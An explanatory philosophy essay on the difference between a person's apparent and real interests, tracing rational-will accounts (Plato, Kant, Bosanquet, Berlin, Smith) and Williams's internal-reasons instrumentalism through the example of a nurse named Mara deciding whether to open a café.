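# Real and apparent interests: three accounts of what a person actually wants

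## What a person wants and what is in her interest

In moral and political philosophy, a person's apparent interests are the things she currently wants or believes to be good for her. Her real interests are the things that are good for her, or that she fundamentally wants, whether or not she now recognises them. The two often coincide. A thirsty woman who wants water, for example, is right that it would do her good. They differ when someone gets what she wanted and ends up worse off in her own judgment. The question is then which of her wants she, or anyone acting on her behalf, should have accepted as a guide to her interests.

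Doctors, parents and economists all face that question, as do political critics, who sometimes argue that a society has taught people to want what harms them. The distinction makes people uneasy, with good reason, because anyone who claims to know another person's real interests has an excuse for overruling her.

### Two senses of "interest"

In *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, Pablo Gilabert gives the example of Tony, who has an interest in working as a firefighter. In the descriptive sense of "interest", this means that Tony likes the idea and wants the job, which anyone could check by asking him or seeing what he applies for. In the normative sense, it means that the job would be good for him, and Tony's word doesn't settle whether that is true. He may be very interested in firefighting even though the job would not be good for him.

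"Good for" is narrower than "good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally admirable whether or not it makes the giver better off. Philosophers use the terms "well-being" and "prudential value" for how well a life is going for the person who lives it.

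An apparent interest can also be a real one, as it is if Tony wants to fight fires and thrives on it. Gilabert calls an interest "merely apparent" only when the thing a person favours does not benefit her.

### Means and ends

A person wants some things for their own sake and others only for what they will bring. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Chris Heathwood (2014) describes someone who wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her coming trip. She has to cancel the trip, and it snows anyway. She gets the snow she wanted, but it does her no good because she wanted it only as a means to good skiing.

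The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) gives an account of how such wants arise. On this account, a person already wants some end for its own sake and comes to believe that a certain step would make it more likely. If she is rational, she then comes to want the step too, often without noticing the reasoning. The new want is stronger the more she cares about the end and the more useful the step seems to her. Philosophers call taking effective means to one's ends instrumental rationality. A person can be faultless at it and still be heading for disaster if the belief behind her want is false.

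The same entry also describes a realizer desire, which is a desire for something that would count as one way of having what the person wants for itself. For example, a man woken by a drunk in the street wants to shout but decides that he would rather not. His restraint is a means if he holds back so that nobody throws rocks at his window. But if he holds back because he wants to be a tolerant person, his restraint is an instance of tolerance, and his desire for it is a realizer desire. Many wants are mixed, as when a father wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would lose sleep otherwise.

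Interests divide in a similar way, into direct and indirect. In Gilabert's example, if friendship is good in itself for someone, she has a direct interest in having friends and an indirect interest in clearing her schedule to see them.

### Subjectivism and objectivism

Subjectivists and objectivists disagree about what makes a thing good for a person. Subjectivists hold that things are good for her because she has the right kind of favourable attitude to them. The standard example is the desire theory, on which a person benefits by getting what she wants. Objectivists hold that some things are good for her whether or not she favours them. On an objective list theory, for example, every good on a certain list improves any life that contains it. The list might include knowledge, achievement and friendship.

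A desire theorist concludes that friendship would not benefit someone who does not want friends and never will. An objectivist who counts friendship as a good concludes that she lacks something that would make her life better, though she never feels the lack. Philosophers still disagree about such cases. Their disagreement reflects an old question: does a person want a thing because it is good for her, or is it good for her because she wants it?

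Even on a subjectivist view, a person can be wrong about her own good. PhilPapers' *Well-Being* defines a subjective theory broadly enough to cover both the favourable attitudes a person has and those she would have "under idealized conditions", meaning with better knowledge, imagination or reasoning. A subjectivist can therefore judge her mistaken by appeal to wants she does not have yet. An objectivist can explain the mistake more easily, since on that view the thing she wants may simply not be good for her, and Gilabert counts this in objectivism's favour. But objectivists have difficulty explaining how something can be good for a person if it does not appeal to her.

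### Mara's café

Suppose Mara, a nurse, wants to put her savings into a café. She expects to have 2,000 a month left after paying every cost except the rent. She believes the rent is 1,000 a month, which would leave a profit of 1,000. In fact the rent is 2,500, so the café would lose 500 a month. She has never run a business. Above all, she wants to be independent. She also craves cigarettes and wishes she did not.

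She wants the café both as a means to independence and as a way of being independent. The income is the means, while being her own boss would make her independent from the first morning. Her mistake about the rent badly undermines the income as a means to independence. It affects being her own boss only indirectly, as each month of trading takes another 500 out of her savings.

A false belief about means is the simplest way for a want to go wrong, and the easiest to correct. A single letter from the landlord would correct Mara's. It would show only that her present plan rests on a wrong number, and that she would want to know. It would not show that she ought to give up on cafés, since she might find cheaper premises or decide that a year as her own boss is worth 6,000.

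Suppose she learns the true rent and finds somewhere she can afford. She still does not know what it is like to run a café, with the hours, the worry about staff and the Sunday evenings spent on the accounts. There is some evidence that people in her position guess badly. *Are newly self-employed overly optimistic about their future well-being?* (Odermatt, Powdthavee and Stutzer, 2021) used German panel data, which follow the same individuals over time, to compare the life satisfaction that newly self-employed people predicted with what they reported five years later. On average, their predictions were too high. An earlier version, *Overoptimistic Entrepreneurs* (2017), found the same among people whose businesses had lasted the five years, so business failure cannot fully explain the result. The economists suggest that people may be too optimistic because they underestimate the workload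 and the loss of leisure.

That finding is about averages, and it compares people's lives with their own forecasts, not with the lives they would have led as employees. Someone can be less happy than she predicted and still be glad that she went. The evidence on forecasting is also mixed. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors*, a 2024 paper on how people predict their own emotions, describes the record as inconsistent, with some studies finding that people overestimate the strength of their future feelings, others that they underestimate it, and others that they predict it accurately. Mara's inexperience is a reason to doubt her picture of café life, but she can't tell from it alone whether the picture is too favorable or too unfavorable.

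Ignorance can make a want a poor guide to a person's interest even when she wants the thing for its own sake. Heathwood imagines being desperate for a slice of cherry pie while unaware of a new, severe allergy to cherries. This want is for the pie itself, so setting aside things wanted only as a means does not exclude it.

A person may also be ignorant of what she is turning down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age and has led a very sheltered life. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener at a grange outside the monastery, but he stays because he has no conception of either life. He may hold no false beliefs about the monastery, yet one of the other lives might have been better for him. If some kind of agency nursing would give Mara the independence she wants, and she has never thought of it, she is in a mild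 version of his position.

Mara's smoking is a different sort of problem. She knows what smoking is like and what it does to people, but she wants to smoke and also wants not to want to. Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire, and course notes from Pomona College on his 1971 paper introduce the idea with a smoker much like Mara. Frankfurt's own example is an unwilling drug addict. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, the addict wants to take the drug and also wants not to take it, and she wants the second desire to be the one that moves her.

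More facts will not always settle a conflict like this. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave an example, which Heathwood retells. Parfit offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will then wake every morning with an overwhelming desire for another dose, which he will always supply. Judged by the number of satisfied wants over a lifetime, the offer looks good, because it meets a strong desire every day. Parfit thought that few people would accept. They would know the whole arrangement beforehand, so a factual mistake is unlikely to explain their refusal. More plausibly, they do not think that every want should count toward what is in their interest.

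The higher-order want is not always the real one. The man woken by the drunk wanted not to act on his urge to shout because he was worried about his window, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a second-order desire of this kind is typically instrumental. Mara's wish to be rid of her craving may likewise rest on beliefs about her lungs or her bank balance, and those beliefs could be false. Some people also never examine their desires. Heathwood objects that if only endorsed wants counted, nothing could go well for these people.

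### Three procedures and two tests

Three kinds of account offer a procedure for getting from Mara's apparent interests to her real ones. The rational-will account starts with everything she is inclined to want. Her real interests are the ends of her rational self, meaning what she would will if her reason governed the rest of her. An account built on her own motives starts with what the British philosopher Bernard Williams called her motivational set, which includes all her desires, loyalties, projects and dispositions to evaluate. One corrects her false beliefs and reasons from those motives to whatever would serve them. A full-information account starts with her present wants. Her real interests are what she would want if she vividly knew all the relevant facts or, in the American philosopher Peter Railton's version, what she would then want for her actual self.

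A successful account must meet two conditions. First, it must allow that Mara can be wrong about her interests. A procedure that returned her present wants unchanged would be pointless, and it would count both the loss-making café and the next cigarette among her real interests. Second, the interests it identifies must still be hers. If someone told Mara that it was in her real interest to stay on the ward because the hospital is short of nurses, or because sensible people prefer a pension, she could fairly reply that this was the hospital's interest, or a sensible person's, and ask what it had to do with her.

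It is much harder to say how tight the connection to her must be. Heathwood quotes the best-known statement of the requirement, which is Railton's: nothing is valuable in itself for a person unless it is tied to something that would appeal to him at least a little, "at least if he were rational and aware". Railton calls a conception of someone's good that might fail to engage him in any such way "intolerably alienated". The clause about being rational and aware can determine whether the requirement is met. Suppose that Mara now finds the thought of staying a nurse dismal, but would choose it if she were fully informed. Staying then meets the requirement only if the clause is included, because the advice to stay rests on what a hypothetical Mara would choose.

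Philosophers also disagree about which theories the requirement applies to. Many have used it to argue against objectivism. James Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, treats it as a basic constraint that all theorists should adopt. Some theorists who start from a list of objective goods try to satisfy it with a hybrid view, on which these goods benefit a person only when she also wants or enjoys them. Andrew Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that every theory must allow that a person can be alienated from her own well-being.

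Alwood has a point. If Mara can be wrong about what is good for her, as the first test allows, then what is good for her will almost certainly fail to appeal to her sometimes. The second test therefore cannot require that she like the verdict. It has to require a weaker connection to Mara as she is now, wanting the café, but one strong enough that she could not dismiss the verdict as being about somebody else.

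## Real interests as the will of the rational self

One old explanation of how Mara could be wrong about what she wants divides her into a part that reasons and a part that craves, fears and gets carried away. On this account, she really wants what the reasoning part wills. Philosophers who take this view say not only that the café would be bad for her, but that she does not really want it.

### The tyrant who does not do what he wants

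In Plato's *Gorgias*, a young rhetorician called Polus admires orators and tyrants because they can kill, banish or rob anyone they like. Socrates answers that such men do what they think best but do not do what they want, and so have no great power. Polus finds this monstrous. Socrates then asks him about ordinary cases of doing one thing for the sake of another. A patient who takes medicine on a doctor's orders wants to be healthy, not to swallow the medicine and suffer. A merchant who goes on a voyage wants the wealth at the end of it, not the danger and trouble.

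With the steps that Plato adds straight afterwards, the argument runs as follows:

1. When someone does one thing for the sake of another, what he wants is the thing he does it for.
2. Killing, banishing and confiscating are neither good nor bad in themselves. A tyrant does them because he thinks he will be better off.
3. So what the tyrant wants is the good, and he wants to do these things only if they really benefit him.
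4. Suppose he banishes a rival and this is in fact bad for him.
5. Then he has done what seemed best to him, but not what he wanted.

Socrates' opening premise is a little careless. Taken literally, it means that nobody ever wants the means to an end, so the patient does not want the medicine even when it works. Two steps later he allows that people do want a means if it serves its end, and he needs only this weaker claim.

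The serious difficulty is that the tyrant is unlike the patient. A patient poisoned by his medicine has failed to get what he wanted, which was health. But the tyrant may have wanted his rival gone, the rival's money and a quiet city, and he may now have all three. To say that he still missed what he wanted, Socrates has to claim that he wanted these things for the sake of a further end, the good. "The good" must also mean what is actually good for the tyrant, because if it means what he takes to be good, he got what he wanted.

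Socrates' reading has some support. In the *Republic*, Plato observes that many people will settle for what merely looks just, but nobody is content with what merely looks good for him. Mara wants a café that will make her independent, and she would not be satisfied with one that only left her believing she was. So she probably does have a general desire for her own real good. But this desire has almost no content, since saints and tyrants share it. Socrates supplies the content later in the dialogue, when he argues that doing injustice is the worst thing that can happen to a person. A tyrant who hears that argument and rejects it still wants whatever is good for him, but it doesn't follow that he wants justice.

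### Kant's proper self

Immanuel Kant gave the reasoning part of a person an aim of its own. In the third section of the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that people must think of themselves in two ways. As parts of nature, they have inclinations, which are caused like everything else in it. As beings who reason and decide, they must regard themselves as free, and therefore as bound only by laws that come from their own reason. Kant identifies a person's "proper self" with this rational will. He holds that people do not ascribe their inclinations to the proper self or hold themselves responsible for having them, but do hold themselves responsible for indulging them at the expense of the moral law.

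The proper self wills the moral law. Kant supports this by arguing that even the worst scoundrel, provided he is used to reasoning, will wish he were honest and kind when shown examples of honesty and kindness. His inclinations get in the way, and he wishes he were free of them. Kant concludes that what the scoundrel experiences as "I ought" is, from the standpoint of his reason, "I will". It feels like a command only because he also has inclinations that pull against it.

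The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a driver who takes one turning after another because he craves cigarettes, though he would rather be rid of the craving. Nobody is stopping him from going where he likes, yet in one sense he is not in control. Isaiah Berlin, in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford, accepts that people do have this kind of experience. A person gives way to an impulse, detests what he is doing even as he does it, and says afterwards that he was not himself. He identifies with the part of him that tried to keep control.

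Mara might say this about her smoking, but not about her wish to be independent, which she neither resents nor wants to lose. Yet Kant counts that wish as an inclination too, along with love and ambition. If her proper self includes only what she wills simply because she is rational, nothing in it distinguishes her from anyone else. From what that self wills, she could work out that she should not lie to the bank about the café's prospects, but not whether running a café would suit her.

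Kant thought that everyone naturally wants to be happy, but that reason could not specify in detail what would make a particular person happy. He also thought that other people should not decide this for her. Berlin quotes him as saying "Nobody may compel me to be happy in his own way" and calling paternalism "the greatest despotism imaginable".

### Bosanquet's real will

In 1899 Bernard Bosanquet, an English follower of Hegel, offered a version that starts from what people actually want. He called the wants a person acts on from moment to moment her "actual will", and tried to work out her "real will" from them. L. T. Hobhouse (1918) quotes the procedure at length in *The Metaphysical Theory of the State* before attacking it.

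Bosanquet starts from the common observation that people would seldom be satisfied if they got what they demand. No single choice contains everything a person wants, so what she wants at any one moment has to be corrected by what she wants at all other moments. Suppose Mara wants to sign any lease she can get after a bad shift, but wants to keep her savings intact on payday. A full statement of her will has to include both wants. At a rent of 2,500 they conflict, so she has to give up one of them.

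Next, Bosanquet says, her will has to be brought into harmony with what other people want, after their wants have been corrected in the same way. He thinks she cannot make her own wants consistent without this. He admits that she would stop recognising her will well before the process was complete, and that a life "ideally without contradiction" would seem quite remote from anything she knows. But he insists that every detail of it would follow necessarily from wishes that people actually have.

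Nobody could calculate what a person's real will is, but Bosanquet argues that communities have been working it out for centuries by trial and error. Their habits and institutions are "the standing interpretation of all the private wills which compose" them. He thinks this interpretation is imperfect but much more complete than the ideas in any one person's mind. A citizen who obeys a law she resents may therefore be obeying her own real will, and Bosanquet uses this argument to defend Rousseau's notorious remark about forcing a man to be free.

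He has a good example from Athens. Themistocles proposed that the city spend the revenue from its silver mines on a fleet instead of sharing it out among the citizens. If the assembly had voted to share out the money, each man would have had what he wanted that day, but Athens would not have had the ships that fought at Salamis. It is quite believable that these men would have been voting against their real interests, because nearly every one of them already wanted not to be conquered, and the fleet was a means to that. The example does not help with an Athenian who, taking all his wants together, would have preferred to have the silver and live under a Persian governor.

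As long as Bosanquet corrects Mara's wants by her other wants, the result is recognisably made out of what she wants. Even then, consistency does not determine which want should give way. If she has three wants and can satisfy any two of them but not all three, dropping any one will make her consistent. If Mara does not choose among the three possible results, the choice falls to whoever interprets her will.

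The result stops being one person's will when other people's wants begin to correct hers. Their wants can matter to her without doing this. The landlord's wish for 2,500 a month is, like the price of flour, a fact about what Mara can get, and if she loves someone, that person's wants matter to her through her own. But Bosanquet needs the landlord's wish to correct Mara's in the way her payday caution corrects her impatience after a bad shift. Suppose the two of them settle on 1,700. She can afford that out of the 2,000 she expects to have, and the landlord can accept it. It is still a bargain between two people, and Mara would still rather pay 1,000, which was never an inconsistent thing to want. Hobhouse makes the general point that assuming a will in harmony with itself must also harmonise with others "begs the principal question of Ethics".

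### John Jones objects

Hobhouse, a liberal and a founder of British sociology, also objects to the earlier steps. He agrees that people make choices that fail to satisfy them, but holds that such a choice is as real as the dissatisfaction behind it. He also denies that people will everything their choices imply. Someone shown a consequence he had not noticed may recoil from it. This seems right, and it undermines Bosanquet's claim about necessary inferences, because someone who discovers what her wants imply can always give up one of them.

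Hobhouse imagines presenting an ordinary man, John Jones, with the life that his rational will is supposed to require. Jones rejects it with scorn because it leaves out his passions, his appetites and his desire to get the better of other people, all of which he finds very real. When someone points out that these desires contradict each other, he replies, "Consistency be hanged!" He will live his life in parts and make each part as good as he can. Argument alone will not persuade him. His emotions and his will would have to change too, and by then, Hobhouse says, he would be a different man. Hobhouse accepts that Jones could change in this way and that the change might be good. But he objects to Bosanquet calling this rational will "real", because it is an ideal and Jones does not have it.

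Bosanquet's defenders might say that "real" only means deep and lasting, as opposed to passing. Hobhouse accepts that contrast, since some moods and actions do belong to a person more than others. But it will not produce the harmony Bosanquet wants, because people's deepest traits often conflict. A man may rightly feel that a passion is fundamental to who he is, yet it may conflict with his public duty or his family, and removing the conflict would mean removing something lasting in him.

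Hobhouse's last objection is to the claim that rational wills form a single will. If Jones and all his neighbours became perfectly rational, they might come to agree and so be alike, but they would still be separate selves. Two people can smell the same rose, and each still has his own experience of smelling it. A father whose child has toothache feels pity or anxiety, not toothache. Hobhouse thinks this separateness matters most when one person uses force on another, because the person who imposes a penalty does not have to suffer it and may have little idea what it is like.

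He thought that the state might be justified in stopping a man from drinking or making him serve in the army. But he thought it mocked the man to tell him that he was still free, on the grounds that society's decision was really his own.

### What Berlin grants and what he denies

Berlin reached a similar conclusion forty years later, and identified the error in the reasoning more exactly. In his lecture, he distinguished negative freedom, or not being interfered with by others, from positive freedom, or being one's own master. Thinking of freedom as self-mastery can lead people to ask which part of the self is the master, and so to set a rational or "real" self over a lower one. Rulers have then identified the real self with something larger than the person, such as a church, a class or a nation.

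It would be easy to take Berlin for an opponent of all talk about real interests, but he grants a good deal. Berlin accepts that one person may know better than another what is good for him. He thinks it "at times justifiable" to coerce people for the sake of something, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He even allows that coercing someone for his own good may increase his liberty. What he rejects is an inference, which can be set out like this:

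1. G is good for X, although X does not see it.
2. If X were rational and understood his interests, he would choose G.
3. Therefore X already wills G, through his real self, whatever he says or does.
4. To make someone do what he himself wills is not to coerce him.
5. Therefore forcing G on X is not coercion, and X is still free.

Berlin can accept that something is good for a person and that she would choose it if she were rational. The mistake, which he calls a "monstrous impersonation", is to conclude that she therefore does choose it. This does not follow, just as the fact that someone would have spoken Greek if she had grown up in Athens does not show that she speaks it.

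Without that step, coercing X may still be right, but it remains coercion, and whoever does it has to show that the benefit to X is worth his loss of liberty. Berlin made the same point in a 1962 television interview, saying that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom." The Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library reproduces the interview on its page for *Two Concepts of Liberty*.

One kind of theory avoids the objection. It holds that G is in X's interest because X would choose G if he were rational, and it need not claim that X has chosen G. Such a theory identifies what is good for X without showing that he has consented to it.

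Berlin mentions a case, from John Stuart Mill, in which the forbidden inference looks harmless. A man is about to cross a bridge that is about to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, so someone holds him back. The rescuer does what the man wants, but only because the man already wants not to fall into the river and doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe. His present wants explain this without any hidden rational self. Berlin moves directly from this case to the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who held that the state may compel the uneducated now because they will see the reasons later. Fichte's case differs from Mill's because the only support for the compulsion may come from wants that the uneducated will have once the state has educated them, and not from any they have now.

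Berlin also tries to explain how admirers of Kant could end up defending paternalism, which Kant detested. If reason leads everyone to the same answers, a lawmaker who consults his own reason has in effect consulted everybody's, and anyone who disagrees must to that extent be irrational. Kant insisted that nobody can do another person's moral reasoning for her. But, as Berlin reads him, he also conceded that a law takes away none of a person's rational freedom if she would approve it as a rational being. Berlin thought that this concession made it possible to justify rule by experts.

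Positive freedom may not deserve the blame. *What (If Anything) is Wrong with Positive Liberty?*, an article in *Critical Review*, finds that Berlin's worries are reasonable for any concept of liberty but not compelling against positive liberty in particular. Berlin partly agrees. He says that the same trick works with negative freedom, since one need only announce that nobody may interfere with the "real" man. He also claims that the idea of self-mastery has lent itself more easily to abuse, but that is a claim about history, and the inference is equally bad with either concept of freedom.

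### Taylor on being wrong about one's own purposes

The philosopher Charles Taylor thought that fear of this danger had led Berlin's allies to too simple a view of freedom. In *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979), he argues that a theory that defines freedom as only the absence of external obstacles ignores internal ones. An irrational fear of public speaking may keep someone out of a career he badly wants. Someone else may find that her spite is wrecking a relationship that matters far more to her, and that she would lose nothing she values if the spite disappeared. People can also be mistaken about which of their feelings are obstacles. A person acting out of spite may well think she is standing up for herself. Taylor therefore concludes that she cannot be the final authority on whether she is free.

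Taylor answers the fear of tyranny by arguing that a person can be wrong about her own purposes without anyone else gaining the right to settle them. Other people may understand her even less well than she does. And if people differ in what fulfils them, no official doctrine could specify in advance what each of them needs. If spite is damaging a relationship she values, a close friend might notice it before she does and tell her. The friend would be appealing to something she already cares about, and she could come to see that the friend was right.

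This is a good reply to the tyrant's apologist. False consciousness means misunderstanding your own interests because of your place in society, and anyone who accuses a whole class of it needs something like this reply. But part of the reply depends on people being different. If all rational people would want the same things, an expert on rationality might know Mara's purposes without ever meeting her.

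### Would rational people want the same things?

Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher, argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that there is reason to expect fully rational people to have the same desires. Unlike Bosanquet's procedure, his starts from each person's own wants and takes no account of anyone else's. Sobel (1999) lists Smith's conditions in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* A fully rational person has no false beliefs and has all the relevant true ones. She makes no mistakes about means and ends, and uses her imagination properly. She is not depressed or apathetic, and she wants her desires to form a coherent and justified whole. Smith was writing about reasons for action, not about well-being. Still, if the desires of everyone who met these conditions converged as he hoped, the rational self would have definite ends that nobody had imposed.

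Smith also made the stronger claim that nobody has any reason to do anything unless rational people converge in this way. He thought a desire was arbitrary if it depended on what a person happened to want to begin with, and he did not see how something arbitrary could justify an action. The agreement has to include every possible rational being, not just everyone alive. Smith (2024) points out in *Rethinking The Moral Problem* that if all actual people happened to want nothing but pleasure, that would be one more accident.

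Differences of taste look like a counterexample, since Smith prefers beer and other people prefer wine. He replies that a person's preferences are part of her circumstances, so beer drinkers and wine drinkers can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to go to the bar that serves good wine. Sobel admires this answer but thinks it leaves much disagreement in place. He borrows the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Someone who treats her dislike of spinach as a matter of taste is willing to eat it if she ever comes to like it, whereas someone whose ideals oppose cruelty wants not to be cruel even if she later comes to want to be.

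Some ideals are personal. A man may want his future self to dress fashionably even if he has stopped caring about clothes by then, without thinking that people who dress shabbily are irrational. Smith is right only if all rational people would draw the line between tastes and ideals in the same place and share all their ideals, including any about clothes.

Sobel sees no need for so much agreement. He likes chocolate ice cream better than vanilla, and that gives him a reason to choose it, whatever other rational beings would want. He finds it hard to take seriously the idea that he would have no reason to avoid pain if even one person failed to converge.

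Sobel also doubts Smith's evidence for convergence. Smith had pointed out that moral arguments often produce agreement, and that people have settled disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel answers that many of those arguments rested on mistakes of fact or logic. Others persuaded people who were in no position to object, or who already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing with the person arguing. Smith needs a run of cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of facts and good reasoning. *Converging on values* (1999), a reply to Smith in the same journal, is also pessimistic about convergence.

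Smith now calls his 1994 argument a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, jokingly named after the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises, finds what seem to him good grounds for rejecting them, and ends up with a coherent set of beliefs and desires. Smith cannot say that the ideal reasoner is whichever of them knows what is really desirable, because he was trying to explain what is desirable by what ideal reasoners would agree on. He still hopes to establish shared moral requirements, but now by deriving them from what it is to be an agent at all.

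If convergence held, the rational self's ends would be definite, but they would not obviously be Mara's. If every possible starting point leads to the same desires, hers makes no difference to where she ends up, and Polus's tyrant would end up with the same ones. Her own tastes would affect the advice she got, but only as part of her circumstances. If convergence fails, what she would want when fully rational depends on what she wanted to begin with, so reason improves her motives rather than replacing them. Sobel notes that we could guarantee agreement by saying that nobody has reasoned properly until she reaches the approved conclusions, but then the agreement would come from our choice of conclusions and not from the reasoning.

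### Mara and her rational self

If Mara signs the lease at 2,500, Socrates will say that she is doing what seems best to her but not what she wants. He has a case about the income, because she has the rent wrong. His case is much weaker about being her own boss, because she will be that from the first morning. Bosanquet's procedure might rule out the lease, and the next cigarette too, by setting them against the other things she wants. But once the procedure includes what the hospital and its patients want, the result could be that she really wants to stay on the ward, and she could fairly reply as John Jones did. On Smith's view, a lot depends on whether rational people would treat her love of independence as a taste, which anyone who has it may indulge, or as an ideal that they would all have to share or reject. A friend who hid the lease until the offer lapsed might save her 500 a month,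 and Mara might even thank the friend later, but she would not have agreed to it.

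## Real interests as what serves a person's own motives

On the instrumentalist account, a person's real interests are whatever would serve her own motives once she has corrected her mistakes. This account requires reason only to help each person reach the ends she already has, which it can do even if it cannot give everyone the same ends. Mara, for example, already values independence, so she only needs to find out how much the rent is.

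The account goes back to David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that we can learn what is true through reason, but reason alone cannot move us to act. Only a passion, by which Hume meant any desire or emotion, can do that. Reason still affects what people want, because some passions rest on mistakes. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop longing for it when he is convinced that it is not, and he will drop a plan when he learns that it will not work. But a passion that rests on no such mistake is not contrary to reason. Hume concluded that someone who knowingly prefers his lesser good to his greater does nothing contrary to reason.

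This is awkward for anyone who wants a theory of interests, because Hume assumes that a person's good is distinct from her strongest preference but does not say here what makes one good greater than another. An instrumentalist about interests has to explain that difference using only the person's motives.

### Petrol and gin

Bernard Williams gave the best-known modern version of the view in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He distinguishes two ways of understanding the claim that someone has a reason to do something. On the internal reading, the claim is true only if doing it would serve one of her motives. On the external reading, it can be true whatever her motives are. Williams defends the internal reading, but he starts from a version he thinks is too simple, in which every desire gives a person a reason to do whatever would satisfy it.

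Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic. The bottle in front of him contains petrol, and he believes that it contains gin. Does he have a reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it? There is something to be said for answering yes. If he drinks it, his desire and his belief will explain why, exactly as they would have done if the bottle had held gin. Williams nevertheless answers that the man has no reason to drink it and only thinks he has. Reasons have to do with a person's rationality as well as with explaining what he did. Williams therefore adopts a rule:

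A desire gives a person no reason to do something if the desire depends on a false belief, or if he is wrong to think that doing it would help satisfy the desire.

Both halves of the rule apply to the petrol example. The man's desire to drink what is in this bottle depends on a false belief. His desire for gin does not, but he is wrong to think that this bottle will satisfy it. He is not irrational, since he acts sensibly given what he believes.

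A person can therefore think she has a reason when she has none, or have a reason without knowing it, because she is unaware of a fact or of one of her own motives. Williams sets a condition for each kind of ignorance. The unknown fact has to be fairly closely related to what she is doing. Otherwise we should say only that she would have a reason if she knew it. An unconscious motive has to bear rationally on the action. If her action merely symbolises what she unconsciously wants, the motive may explain her behaviour without giving her a reason for it.

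Williams shortens "motivational set" to S and uses "desire" loosely for anything in it. In later papers he put his condition in the form philosophers now usually quote: a person has a reason to do something only if there is "a sound deliberative route" from her S to her doing it.

### What deliberation can do

How much Mara can learn from this account depends on what counts as deliberating. She can correct her beliefs, as the man with the petrol should have done, and she can look for means to her ends. But Williams does not think that discovering a means is practical reasoning in itself. Mara could become independent by robbing the hospital pharmacy, but knowing this would not help her decide what to do. She is looking for the cheapest, most convenient or most pleasant way, which depends on her other motives.

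She can also pursue her aims in sequence. She might stay on the ward for another two years, save money, and then open the café. Some of her deliberation will be about what an aim amounts to. Williams's example is someone who wants an entertaining evening and has to decide what would make one. Mara has to decide what would make her independent. Perhaps she needs to have no boss, or perhaps only to choose her own shifts, in which case agency nursing would do. When she cannot reconcile two aims, she can ask which matters more to her. Williams adds that she need not treat both as amounts of a single commodity. Mara can decide that a year as her own boss matters more than 6,000 without converting either into units of happiness.

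A person may also want something only because she has not imagined it in enough detail, and she may stop wanting it when she does. Mara might picture doing the accounts on a wet Sunday evening and find that the café no longer appeals to her. She might also picture something she had never thought of and start to want it. Deliberation can therefore change the motives it starts from, and Williams says that we should not think of S as fixed.

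With these additions, the account covers far more of what people do when they make up their minds, but it gives less definite answers. If deliberation consisted only of calculating means, an adviser who knew the facts and the strength of Mara's desires could in principle work out the result without consulting her. But nobody can calculate what she will find when she imagines running a café, and she might find different things on different evenings. Williams accepts that there is an "essential indeterminacy" in what counts as rational deliberation, and that no fixed boundary separates it from inspiration and conversion.

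Williams thinks a theory of reasons is better for admitting this vagueness, and he is probably right about reasons, since a person can have reasons to do several incompatible things. The vagueness is a bigger problem for real interests. If one careful train of thought leads Mara to the café and another leads her back to the ward, we can't say that either revealed the interest she had all along. Other people can also influence which train of thought she follows. Williams mentions that their persuasion may stimulate a person's imagination, and that this matters in politics. An estate agent and a bankrupt café owner would each help Mara imagine the life vividly, but they would emphasize different facts. One remedy is to require that she imagine every relevant fact equally vividly, as full-information accounts do.

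### The lease at 2,500

Mara's mistake about the rent is much like the mistake about the petrol. The café will bring in no income, so her desire for money gives her no reason to sign. The missing fact is also closely tied to her decision, because the landlord has written it in the document she is about to sign.

But Mara's wish to be her own boss involves no such mistake, so she still has a reason to sign at 2,500. Having a reason to do something, as Williams uses the phrase, does not mean having most reason to do it, and she has to weigh this reason against losing 500 a month. An instrumentalist can tell her that one of the reasons she has been counting is not a reason, but he cannot tell her that signing is against her real interests until she has done the weighing.

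A friend who told Mara the true rent would be giving her information she needs for a decision she is already trying to make, and Mara could hardly reply that it had nothing to do with her. The friend would not need to claim that some rational part of Mara had already rejected the lease.

### Owen Wingrave's family

An instrumentalist has more trouble when a person's motives contain nothing to appeal to. Williams takes the example of Owen Wingrave, from a story by Henry James. All Owen's male ancestors were soldiers, and his family insist that he join the army too, but he hates everything about military life. His family might say that there is a reason for him to enlist, and they would not withdraw the claim even if they learned that no deliberation from his own motives would lead him to enlist. They must therefore mean it in the external sense.

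Williams argues that they are wrong, or at least that they have not said anything clear:

1. If something is a reason for acting, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what he does intentionally.
3. The family tradition does not motivate Owen. It could help to explain his enlisting only if he came to believe that it was a reason, and so gained a new motive.
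4. He would have to gain this motive by deliberating correctly. His family might also stir him into it with a moving speech, but that would not show that they had been right.
5. Owen has no motive from which such deliberation could start. If he had one, he would have had an internal reason to enlist all along.

Williams's argument depends almost entirely on its last step, which assumes that reasoning about what to do has to begin from something the person already cares about. Kant denied this. Michael Smith in effect denied it too, when he argued that fully rational people would all come to want the same things. If they would, Owen could reason his way to the right motives from any starting point. Williams says he sees no reason to think this possible, which leaves his opponents to show that it is but does not refute them. Philosophers also dispute what the argument is. Stephen Finlay, in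 *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, describes four variants of the usual interpretation, finds weaknesses in them all, and proposes another.

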